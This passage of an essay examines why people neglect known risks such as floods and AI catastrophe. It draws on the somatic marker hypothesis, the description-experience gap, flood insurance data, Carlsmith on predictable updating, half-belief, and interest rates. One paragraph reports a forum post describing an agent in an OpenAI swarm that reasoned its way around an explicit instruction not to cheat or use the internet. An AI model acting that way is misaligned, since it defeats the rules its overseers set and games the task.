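In their reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues say that their theory was never mainly about unconscious knowledge. They argue that a person needs some kind of stop signal to give up a choice that used to pay, and that this signal is emotional. The students knew which decks were best more reliably than they chose them, which Bechara and colleagues take as evidence that knowledge isn't enough even for people with healthy brains. Maia and McClelland's explanation was that some students may have been exploring the other decks or taking a chance.

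Later studies have found only a weak bodily signal in healthy players. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined results from 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory sweating and success in the game, so sweating accounts for about 5% of the differences in players' success. In eight studies that compared the decks, the difference in sweating was even smaller, and Simonovic and colleagues suspect that journals published positive results more readily than others. The correlation also may not reflect warnings. According to Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, players who sweat more over the whole game may simply be paying more attention to it.

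Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues therefore analyzed the choices of 49 players card by card. When a player sweated more than she usually did, the odds that her next card came from a bad deck were 14% higher. This effect seemed limited to roughly the first 30 cards. They consider the result consistent with Damasio's theory because the signal comes before risky choices, but a player who sweats and then draws from a bad deck anyway has not acted on the warning.

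Other versions of the game have given the theory less support. *Go for broke* (Russo, 2017) asked players to lose as much as they could. They learned to do it, but sweating had no consistent link with choosing the wrong decks. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) replaced the decks with two "money machines", one of which changed from the better choice to the worse one partway through. Players adapted, though imperfectly, and sweating before a choice did not reliably predict good choices in either of two experiments. Each experiment had only 36 players, so it could have missed a small effect. Even the theory's supporters acknowledge that there is little good evidence that bodily responses like sweating cause decisions.

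### Knowing the odds and preferring the worse bowl

Healthy people can also know the odds and choose against them. Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict between intuitive and rational processing*, offered people $1 each time they drew a red jelly bean. They could draw from a small bowl, where 1 bean in 10 was red, or a large one with more red beans but worse odds. When 9 of the large bowl's 100 beans were red, 61% of people chose it, and 40% did when only 7 were. Denes-Raj and Epstein report that people knew the probabilities were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. The same thing happened, less strongly, when drawing a red bean meant losing $1.

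The game shows a conflict between knowledge and feeling in people without brain damage, but some of the bad choices were probably due to carelessness. Dale, Rudski and colleagues (2007), in *Innumeracy and incentives*, ran a computer version with marbles in which the large urn sometimes had the better odds. Students chose correctly about 76% of the time when the large urn was better and only 59% of the time when the small one was. The preference for large numbers is therefore real, but students still chose wrongly about a quarter of the time when that preference favored the correct urn. Paying students for each red marble made them more accurate overall but did not reduce their preference for the large urn.

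Mistakes were also cheap. Choosing a 7 in 100 chance of winning over a 1 in 10 chance cost three cents a draw on average, and a person might happily pay that for the pleasure of seeing more red beans. Concluding that a feeling could make someone leave a house uninsured is a much bigger step.

People also give too much weight to large counts when they judge dangers. *A methodological approach to ratio bias* describes a 1997 study in which Yamagishi gave people death rates for well-known causes of death. They rated a cause as riskier when they read how many people it killed in every 10,000 than when they read how many it killed in every 100. Some even rated a disease that kills 1,286 people in 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 in 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. So the householder might worry more if she hears that 2,600 in every 10,000 houses like hers will flood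 within thirty years than if she hears that her own chance is 26%.

### One child and many

If people act on feeling, and feeling depends on pictures, then a disaster that kills a million people should not move them much more than one that kills a thousand, because nobody can picture either number. Slovic calls this psychophysical numbing. In his 1997 study with David Fetherstonhaugh and others, people thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 than to save the same number in a camp of 250,000. They cared about the proportion saved, which seems inconsistent with the jelly bean study, where the absolute number swayed people too much. People may have gone by whatever made the stronger impression in each case, but that is easier to identify afterwards than to predict.

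In the best-known experiment on single victims, published in 2007, Deborah Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people to fill in a survey and then gave them a chance to donate some of the money to a charity. Some read statistics about hunger in Africa, and others read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. Those who read about Rokia gave about twice as much. People who saw the statistics beside her story gave less than those who read the story alone, as if the numbers had reduced their sympathy.

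This result has not held up well. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found that, on average, identifying a victim had only a very small effect on people's willingness to help (a correlation of 0.05). Maximilian Maier and colleagues then repeated the 2007 study with about a thousand Americans online and found no sign that people would give more to Rokia. Even a strong effect would have been only indirect evidence about flood insurance, because giving to a stranger differs from protecting oneself. But these findings do weaken the popular advice to replace statistics about a danger with the story of one person.

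### Dangers that nobody dreads

Slovic's surveys suggest which dangers people will feel little about. People dread hazards that seem catastrophic and out of their control. A river the householder has walked beside for twenty years doesn't seem that way, and neither does a coding agent that stops as soon as the developer presses a key. Radon has no smell, and there is nothing to picture. If precaution follows feeling, we would expect people to neglect all three, however good their information is. We would also expect a new flood map that doubled the householder's estimated risk of flooding to affect her less than an hour spent helping a neighbour shovel mud out of a kitchen.

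If this view is right, two neighbours who both put their chance of a flood at 26% should also behave differently if only one of them worries about it. To test this, researchers have to measure worry separately from behaviour. Otherwise they can say that anyone who buys insurance felt enough dread and anyone who doesn't felt too little, and no result could count against the view.

Measuring people's worry still wouldn't show that it caused them to take precautions. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine that they were in a taxi, five miles from their destination, and discovered that the driver was drunk. The students thought they would worry more than the average student at their university and be more likely to get out and walk. The larger the difference a student predicted in worry, the larger the difference they predicted in the likelihood of getting out (a correlation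 of 0.58). Worry may be what would make them get out, but someone who expects a crash has reason both to worry and to get out, and she might get out just as quickly if she felt calm. Loewenstein and colleagues similarly concede that the brain-damaged patients' injuries may have affected more than their emotions.

Experiments that change people's feelings are more convincing. Raghunathan and Pham made some people anxious and others sad. The anxious people tended to prefer options with low risk and low reward, while the sad people tended to prefer options with high risk and high reward. Shiv and Huber asked people to choose between products, some of which had a worrying drawback, such as a computer's lack of protection against power failures. People who thought about their feelings gave that drawback more weight, unless the experimenters had told them not to picture themselves using the product.

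So feelings can change choices, at least in a laboratory. But to explain why the householder didn't insure, one must also show that she would have insured if she had felt an ordinary amount of fear, which is harder. A frightening photograph might get her to call the insurer even if too little fear wasn't the reason she was uninsured, just as a $500 voucher might get her to call even though the lack of a voucher wasn't the reason.

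## Third view: people learn danger from experience and discount description

Someone who has been through a flood may be more willing to insure than the householder because she is more afraid of another one. She has also learned about floods from experience, which can matter even when little emotion is involved. People treat rare events differently when they read the odds than when they discover them by trying. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

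### Reading the odds and finding them out

The best-known demonstration came in 2004 from Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They asked 100 students in Israel to choose between pairs of options, for points worth two cents each. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each press of a button showed one outcome, drawn at random from that option, and the students could press both buttons as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real money. There were six problems, and 25 students answered each version of each problem:

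| Better option on average | Alternative | Chose the better option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
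| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The choice between losing 3 for sure and a 10% chance of losing 32 is the most like buying insurance, with the sure loss as the premium. Most of the students who read the odds chose the sure loss, while most of those who sampled took the gamble. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if the samplers gave the rare outcome too little weight.

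The samplers had mostly seen too little of the rare outcome to take it seriously. They typically drew about 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from the gamble with the 10% chance of a large loss has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of never seeing the loss. In that problem, 12 of the 25 samplers saw the loss less often than its true odds would predict, and all 12 chose the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as predicted, only six chose the gamble. The samplers also seemed to rely more on their later draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so this habit makes people neglect it even more.

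### Dry decades

The same thing can happen on a flood plain. Suppose a thousand households each face an independent 1% chance of a flood every year, and none has seen a flood map. The chance of ten dry years is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, so after a decade roughly 900 households have seen no flood. If they judge by experience alone, they will put the yearly risk at zero. The other hundred or so have had at least one flood and will put it at 10% or more. These estimates average about 1%, but no household could get that figure from its own ten years. Nine households in ten would neglect the danger even if they all remembered perfectly and felt exactly as much fear as their experience justified.

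Twenty dry years would give a careful householder little reason to stop believing the map. A house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding has an 82% chance of staying dry that long, and a house with a 0.1% chance has a 98% chance, so twenty dry years are only 1.2 times as likely at the much safer house. A developer can get the same weak reassurance much faster. If the chance of a ruinous deletion is one in a thousand per session, as in the earlier invented example, he also has an 82% chance of getting through 200 sessions unharmed, which takes fifty working days at four sessions a day.

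Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that unrepresentative samples explain almost all of the 2004 result. They had 46 students sample, choose, and then estimate the probabilities, and the estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a typical correlation of 0.97. When Fox and Hadar replaced the true odds with these estimates, most of the choices fitted prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. The theory holds that people give rare outcomes more weight than they deserve, and the students did give rare events plenty of weight if they had come across them.

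This explains well why people neglect a danger they don't know about, but the householder knows about hers. Someone who never drew the large loss had no idea it was there. The householder has read a description, and the students who read descriptions mostly paid the premium. If the gap alone determined her choice, her flood map should make her more eager to insure than the odds justify. This view can explain her inaction only if experience can also outweigh a description that a person has read and accepts.

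There is some evidence that a handful of results can change people's choices even when they already know the odds. Ido Erev, one of Hertwig's co-authors, describes experiments in which people read that they could lose 1 for certain or take a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They then chose repeatedly and saw the result each time. At first they tended to take the certain loss, but in fewer than five rounds they came to prefer the gamble. The two options had the same average loss, so switching was not an error.

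Small samples also can't explain the whole gap. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap was smaller than in 2004, at about 10 or 13 percentage points depending on how they measured it, but it was about 20 points when one option was safe, as insurance is. In 36% of the trials where people decided when to stop sampling, they had missed at least one possible outcome. But the gap remained even in trials where people had seen the outcomes at very nearly their true rates, in five of the six problems that had enough such trials to analyse.

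Part of the remaining gap may be reasonable. A few draws leave a lot of doubt about the odds that a stated probability would remove, and Klingebiel and Zhu found that people who sample respond to how much confidence their sample warrants. But doubt about the odds doesn't excuse inaction by a householder who trusts her flood map.

### Insurance after a flood

If experience is what the householder lacks, people should buy insurance after a flood, even when the flood tells them almost nothing new. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tested this with records of every policy in the US government's flood insurance programme. In communities hit by a large flood, policies per person rose 8% in the year of the flood and peaked the next year at 9% above their old level. They then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. Detailed flood maps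 were available throughout, and insurance prices barely changed after a flood.

People who used the whole record would have reacted much less. If a county has had five floods in fifty years, its estimated yearly chance of a flood is 10%, and another flood the next year raises the estimate only to 6 in 51, or just under 12%. Gallagher found that purchases better fitted a model in which floods count for less over time. If, for illustration, each flood lost a tenth of its weight every year, one from ten years ago would count for about a third as much as one from this year. In a later summary, Gallagher (2014) contrasts this with a study of a cancer cluster, where all the cases occurred within three years and homeowners seem to have considered all of them.

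The decline could come from migration as well as forgetting, since people who lived through the flood may move away and newcomers may not know about it. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, but counties that many people moved into didn't differ clearly from the rest.

People also responded to floods they had only seen on television. Homeowners whose own communities stayed dry, but who got the same local stations as a flooded one, increased their flood insurance purchases by about a third as much as the people who were flooded. It made no difference how far away they lived, or whether the flooded county had a similar history of floods to their own, so they can't have been learning much about their own risk. They hadn't been flooded themselves, and a news report is a description, so they were probably moved by how recent and vivid the flood was.

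A federal rule may account for most of the increase, because households in high-risk areas that accept federal disaster aid must then buy flood insurance. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities* (Kousky, 2016) found that purchases on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts rose by 7.2% in the year after a hurricane, but that voluntary purchases rose by only 1.5% after accounting for the policies that aid recipients had to buy. But *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) still found a 7% rise in places where flood insurance is voluntary, though it was gone after five years. The aid requirement also can't explain the television effect, since most of those homeowners would have had no damage to claim for.

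Even the largest of these estimates is small. If 20 of every 100 houses had insurance before a flood, a 9% rise would bring the number to about 22. Gallagher's figures cover whole communities, so many of the other 78 houses may have stayed dry, but their owners still didn't insure them after seeing a flood in their own town.

### Climate change and distance

Elke Weber, who also worked on the 2004 experiment, used the gap to explain why so few people are alarmed by climate change. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she argued that worry drives people to take precautions and that recent personal experience strongly influences how they judge a risk. Most people know about climate change from graphs and forecasts, which worry them very little. She suggested simulating its effects on places that people live in or love, but warned that this might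 make them worry less about other dangers.

This view is partly a version of the second, because it holds that experience works by producing feeling. A survey by one of Weber's doctoral students later gave it some support. Weber (2020) reports in *Seeing Is Believing* that respondents dreaded climate change much less than the average hazard, but dreaded the extreme weather that it makes worse.

Weber doesn't conclude that campaigners should frighten people, because fear is unpleasant and people often get rid of it by doing one thing and then stopping, even if that thing isn't very effective. She first noticed this among farmers in Illinois. The householder, for example, might buy a torch and some sandbags after a flood in the next town, feel better, and never call the insurer. People can also draw different lessons from the same experience. When two neighbours bail out the same cellar, only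 the one who already believed in climate change may see it as a cause of the flood.

Another common explanation is that climate change seems too far away. Psychological distance is how remote something seems in time, place, social relation or likelihood. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal-level theory, people think about remote things in general terms and near things in detail. For example, a person moving house thinks about a fresh start a year ahead and about packing boxes the day before. A flood in 2060 would therefore seem abstract, and people seldom change their finances because of something abstract. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) gives the example of campaign pictures of animals that most people will never encounter, which make the problem seem abstract.

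The evidence for distance as a barrier is weak. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews the research and finds that most people in opinion polls already think climate change is happening now and close to them. People who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer doesn't reliably get them to do more. Researchers have also had trouble creating a sense of distance in the laboratory. Pashler and colleagues, for example, failed to replicate the experiments with points on a graph.

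These findings weaken Weber's argument less. A person can believe that climate change is happening close by, in her own county, because she read it in the newspaper, but she still knows about it only from a description.

### Being frightened in advance

Nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, so everyone who believes in that danger has learned of it from arguments or from much smaller incidents. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that he found the case for worrying about AI strong and went to work on the subject, but the danger didn't feel real to him. He pictured charred cities when he thought of nuclear war, but for an AI catastrophe he tried to picture tiny robots and couldn't. Later, language models improved about as fast as he had expected, but he was still shaken when he used them.

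Carlsmith thinks he had made an error of reasoning. If a person already expects to see something, and expects it to frighten her for good reason, she shouldn't wait until she sees it. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she may have later, each weighted by how likely she is to end up with it. His example concerns GPT-6, which was then a future model. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be alarmingly intelligent. If it is, she will put the chance of a catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her probability today should then be:

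0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

She may give a much lower figure because the model is still abstract to her. Say she thinks now that an alarming GPT-6 would raise her estimate only to 20%. She should then be happy to agree that, if the model does turn out that way, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, since she expects it to be worth $20 to her. When the model arrives and she is at 50%, the ticket is worth $50 to her and she has to sell it for $30. (Nobody could collect on such a ticket, but her estimates are inconsistent all the same.)

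The averaging rule also limits how confidently a person can expect to become more worried. If her probability is now p, and there is a chance q that it will later be x times as large, that possibility alone contributes q × x × p to the average. The average must equal p, so q can't be more than 1/x. She can't consistently think her estimate is more than 50% likely to double, or more than 10% likely to rise tenfold.

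Carlsmith applied this to himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. These figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI was built. He realised he would be much more frightened at that point than 8% suggested, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

A person can still reasonably expect her worry to grow. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will soon pass a sign telling her so. She will probably see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%, as she expected, though a jump to 50% would be odd.

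The argument also depends on trusting one's later self. Someone afraid of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but this is no reason to think so at home. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self about AI because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call.

Similar reasoning applies to the householder, though to her actions more than her beliefs. Suppose she knows she would call the insurer to buy flood cover the week after a flood. The flood would barely change the odds of another one, so if buying cover would be right then, it is very probably right now. If it isn't worth the money now, she should expect the later purchase to be a waste.

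### Whether the gut is right

An empiricist could reply that a person who accepts the arguments about AI but feels calm may be right to feel calm. David Hume held that people learn what causes what only from experience, and nobody has experience of machines far more intelligent than people. He also warned against reasoning through a long chain of consequences, because some event is sure to upset it. If an argument has five steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole argument has about a one in three chance of holding (0.8^5). Someone who finds every step convincing but the conclusion unreal may be sensing this without calculating it.

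Carlsmith used to give this a lot of weight, and he still thinks a sceptical gut can protect people from being talked into things. But he points out that most people's guts don't expect them to die, either. Feeling calm is evidence of safety only if one would feel less calm in a more dangerous world. If nobody had experienced the hazard, people would probably feel calm in both the safer and the more dangerous world, just as the householder feels the same on an ordinary day whether the flood is coming the next day or in ninety years. Hume's argument better supports being unsure. Someone who is unsure whether a chain of reasoning holds can't give its conclusion a probability near zero, and a one in three chance of catastrophe would be terrible.

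A 2026 forum post, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, illustrates the change that Carlsmith wanted people to anticipate. Its author worked for an AI safety organisation and put the chance of catastrophe at between 5% and 15%, but didn't really believe that the more extreme events could happen. That changed after an incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. According to the post, one agent had reasoned its way around an explicit instruction not to cheat or use the internet. The author now feels that things are heading towards a serious loss of control unless society responds. This was partly ordinary learning, because the incident was new evidence about how such agents behave. The author had only read about it, like the homeowners who saw somebody else's flood on television.

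Coming to feel a danger on a gut level can do harm. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith's essay, describes what happened after its author began to feel both the danger from AI and the certainty of dying one day. The author became depressed, lost much of the motivation to work, and thought less clearly, but also examined those beliefs about AI much more closely and thought hard about some philosophical questions. This is one person's account, and the author mentions a history of obsessive rumination and other troubles at the time. The author had also always been good at acting on beliefs without feeling them, and so had little to gain from the change. Carlsmith replied that what people should believe and how they should handle their feelings about it are separate questions, and that both matter.

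## Fourth view: many people do not fully believe what they say

The person who wrote the forum post about OpenAI's swarm had estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe without really believing in the more extreme possibilities. Taken at face value, this means the writer just had a number to give when asked, not a belief that a feeling or an experience could turn into action. Some philosophers and psychologists think this is common, and that many people who seem not to act on their beliefs don't fully hold them. They disagree about what such people have instead of full belief.

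### Half-belief and in-between belief

Price explained half-belief, which Gendler was careful to distinguish from alief, in *Half-Belief*, one of his Gifford Lectures. A half-believer may be very confident at some times and not at all at others, although his evidence hasn't changed. A weak belief is steadier. Someone who thinks, without being sure, that a letter will come tomorrow stays moderately confident all day unless he learns something new. Price describes a man who is devout on Sundays. In church he agrees with what he hears and feels real reverence, so he isn't a hypocrite, but during the week he hardly ever prays or forgives anybody. Another man will step into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but when he is about to miss a train he walks straight under the ladder and realises afterwards that he felt no qualms. Price says that such a person has "thrown off" the half-belief.

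The householder might only half-believe that she is at risk of a flood. With the map in front of her, she says 26% and means it, but when the insurer quotes a premium, she feels sure that the river will stay where it is. If she is like the man with the ladder, she will still take precautions that require almost no money or effort. He has no qualms about walking under a ladder to catch a train, which suggests that he only half-believes it is unlucky. Someone who fully believed it might also walk under the ladder, having decided that the train was worth some bad luck, but would presumably feel uneasy.

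Schwitzgebel doubts that people like this switch between believing and not believing. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he imagines Juliet, a white philosophy professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised when a black student says something clever. If she believed in equality only while arguing for it, it would be hard to say what she believes while mowing the lawn. She might also undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. Schwitzgebel thinks she is somewhere between believing and not believing. He compares her to a computer that isn't simply stable or unstable, because it tends to crash only after a print job.

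Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a cluster of tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways. He quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tells others so and draws conclusions from it, but is also prone "to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Sometimes a person has an ordinary reason for not showing one of these tendencies. A skater may fail to warn the others because he would enjoy watching them fall in, and a householder who can't afford flood insurance may still fully believe that his home is at risk. But a householder who can afford it, and who neither buys it nor shudders at the thought of a flood, lacks some of the tendencies that make up the belief.

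This makes in-between belief hard to separate from missing alief. Someone who says the ice is thin but feels no alarm is an example of both. Gendler would say this person believes in the danger but lacks an alief, whereas Schwitzgebel would count the lack of alarm against the belief itself. He regards the choice as a practical one. If we say Juliet believes whatever she sincerely affirms, we can predict which side she will take in a debate, but we can't advise a black student on whether to take her class.

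In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne argues for tying belief to action. Gendler ties it to speech because she thinks what people affirm responds to evidence in a way their automatic responses don't. Marley-Payne answers that what people say responds to evidence unevenly too. A man may insist that nothing is wrong with eating meat, whatever he hears about slaughterhouses, and then change his mind when he visits one. In an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine, basketball experts who had to give reasons before predicting a result were less accurate than experts who didn't. If belief depends on action, the householder believes her house is safe, whatever she says. That is a strange thing to say of someone who worked out the odds herself, and the view comes close to making it impossible, by definition, to fail to act on a belief.

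### Beliefs that show allegiance

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen thinks that people use the word "belief" for two different attitudes. Factual beliefs, such as the belief that there is milk in the fridge, respond to evidence and guide a person whenever they are relevant. The other attitudes, which he calls "credences", respond much less to evidence, and people use them to show which group they belong to and what they value. (Most philosophers use "credence" to mean a degree of belief.) People act on these credences in some settings, such as a church, but not when it really matters to get things right. In Philosophy Talk's *Theological Correctness Part II*, he argues that religious people are sincere in what they profess, but that their attitude toward it isn't factual belief.

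An extreme claim is a good way to show allegiance, since outsiders are unlikely to make it. It would also be hard to live by, so people have a reason to keep it from affecting most of their decisions. This could happen with AI. In some circles a newcomer can show that she is serious by putting the chance of catastrophe at 40%, and in others she can do it by calling the whole idea hype. Her answer might be better evidence of who her friends are than of what she will do. The flood map's "1% a year" is different, because repeating it doesn't show allegiance to any group.

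### Distant evidence and thin beliefs

Other writers think there is only one kind of belief and explain the inaction in other ways. Sommer (2026), in *In the Mind or in the World?*, proposes that beliefs differ in where the evidence for them is. People usually agree about what they can all see, such as whether it is raining. Evidence about politics is scattered, so each person has a different small part of it. Someone may reasonably dismiss a good objection to a political belief, because the experts they trust could have an answer to it.

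Reminders to act may be as remote from daily life as the evidence. A believer sees more reminders of God in church than at the supermarket, so it isn't surprising that he is more pious on Sundays. Similarly, the householder has never seen the river records that show her flood risk, and nothing in her kitchen reminds her of it. If a lack of reminders is her only problem, a line on her gatepost showing how high the water could come should help, even if it doesn't frighten her.

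Levy, in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, agrees with Sommer that belief is a single kind of state, but thinks distance explains only a little. People often need to take an expert's word even when they have all the evidence. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Most people think switching makes no difference, though it wins two times in three. When Marilyn vos Savant gave the correct answer in a magazine, she received more than 10,000 letters deriding her. The writers had everything they needed to work out the answer, but would have done better to defer to her.

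Someone who takes an expert's word often learns only a sentence, with few connections to anything else she knows. Levy's example is evolution. Even people who have studied it at college tend to reason in ways that conflict with it. They believe in it, but understand it too poorly to see what follows from it. Levy also finds it hard to know exactly how to act on his own belief that all people are equal.

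A thin belief of this kind doesn't explain why the householder or the developer fails to act. The householder knows she would have to call an insurer, and the developer knows he could use a sandbox.

### People who didn't mean it

Levy also thinks that many people don't believe what they tell researchers. Schaffner and Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's first inauguration and Barack Obama's, and asked which showed more people. The answer was easy to see, but a substantial minority of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's crowd, which was smaller, while Clinton voters and independents did not. Levy thinks it very implausible that these Trump voters saw more people in that photograph, and concludes that they were expressing support for Trump. He and Ross later repeated the study with the same result.

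Other people give false answers for fun. In 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that 4% of Americans were swallowing bleach to prevent or treat COVID-19. Litman and colleagues repeated the survey with extra questions to catch people who weren't answering seriously. They removed everyone who claimed, for instance, to have died of a heart attack or to be able to name every US senator in history from memory. After they also removed people who had clicked "yes" by accident or had swallowed a cleaning product by mistake, no reports of swallowing bleach remained.

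Ross, Levy and colleagues invented a conspiracy theory in which the Canadian armed forces are secretly developing an army of super-intelligent giant raccoons to invade nearby countries. In their survey, 104 people endorsed it and 940 rejected it. Of those who endorsed it, 68% also said that man-made global warming is a hoax, compared with 14% of the others. Removing the raccoon believers therefore lowers the share of people who call global warming a hoax from about 19% to 14%, so most of that belief survives. For stranger theories, such as the one that 5G towers spread the coronavirus, the number of sincere believers was close to zero. Insincere answers matter most when few people really hold a belief, because a handful of jokers can then outnumber the believers. (Some of the 104 may have been very credulous and not joking, in which case they could have meant their other answers too.)

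Levy uses these results to explain "Pizzagate", the theory that senior Democrats were abusing children at a pizzeria in Washington. Many millions of Americans said they believed it, but few acted. Sommer suggests that most of them lived too far away, or thought it too dangerous to intervene. Levy replies that, if the polls were right, several hundred thousand believers lived within easy driving distance and thousands of them owned guns. Levy argues that some would have organised a rescue if they had truly believed the theory.

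Lopez and Hillygus flagged 55% of the people who said they believed in Pizzagate as probably insincere. This is better evidence of disbelief than inaction is, because inferring disbelief from inaction assumes that belief leads to action, which is the point in question. But if the other 45% were sincere, there could still have been more than a hundred thousand believers near Washington. Levy thinks that some people enjoy a conspiracy theory so much that they mistake their absorption in it for belief. Some people who said that the pandemic was planned pointed out that "delta omicron" is an anagram of "media control", and he finds it hard to believe that they were even trying to work out what had happened.

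The householder is not answering to support a party or to play a joke. Insincere answers are a bigger problem in surveys about remote dangers, where people lose nothing by their answer and may please somebody with it.

### Repeating an expert's probability

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Suppose a nurse reads this and tells her friends that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. It isn't obvious what she would do differently if she believed it, since she can't buy insurance against it and may reasonably go on nursing. Levy's idea of a thin belief describes her much better than it describes the householder.

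But she should draw some conclusions. A 10% chance of dying is much larger than most risks she already takes precautions against, so she should want to know why the researchers gave that figure and when they expect such AI to arrive. She should care what her government does about it. She also has slightly less reason to save for old age, and researchers could measure this.

Someone who expects extinction can't collect her winnings from an ordinary bet on it, but she can take the money first. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that everybody will be dead in twenty years. A friend lends her $100 now, and she promises to repay him in twenty years if they are both alive. If she has no other reason to prefer money now, and ignores her other chances of dying, she should be willing to promise up to $111, because a 90% chance of paying $111 costs her about $100 on average. In a forum post that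 preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give a more extreme example. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year, and otherwise expects the same income as now, should want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%.

### What interest rates might show

If enough people expected AI either to kill them or to make them very rich, they would all have less reason to save. Savings would be scarcer, and borrowers would have to pay more for them. Chow and colleagues therefore argue that real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, should be high if investors expect transformative AI. By this they mean AI that either causes human extinction or raises economic growth to about 30% a year. They start from a standard formula:

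r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

They also built a model that allows for uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. In this model, a 50% chance of arrival by 2027 would add 13 percentage points to the 30-year real interest rate, and a 50% chance by 2032 would add 6.5. The US rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Halperin put it at 2.75% in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March. This was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but he thought it was far below what it would be if investors agreed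 with people in San Francisco about how soon AI will transform the economy.

Some evidence suggests that people who expect to die early do behave as the argument requires. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which lowers life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both groups had much more personal reasons to believe they were in danger than the nurse has.

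Low interest rates are still weak evidence of disbelief. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that people save more when they are unsure how AI will affect them, which pushes rates down. Growth also might not discourage saving if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, or if there are always new things to buy, though neither exception applies to extinction. Someone who expects a sudden catastrophe has little reason to bet that rates will rise, because she may die before other investors change their minds, but she still has a reason to borrow. High rates would be just as hard to interpret, because they could reflect either hope or fear. In the model, raising the chance that transformative AI is fatal from 0% to 100% increases the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

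Long-term interest rates have also fallen around major AI releases, which the simple argument doesn't predict. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major models. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. If investors thought that AI would never have much effect, it is hard to see why a new model would affect government bonds at all. But if the releases made them expect faster growth or extinction, yields should have risen.

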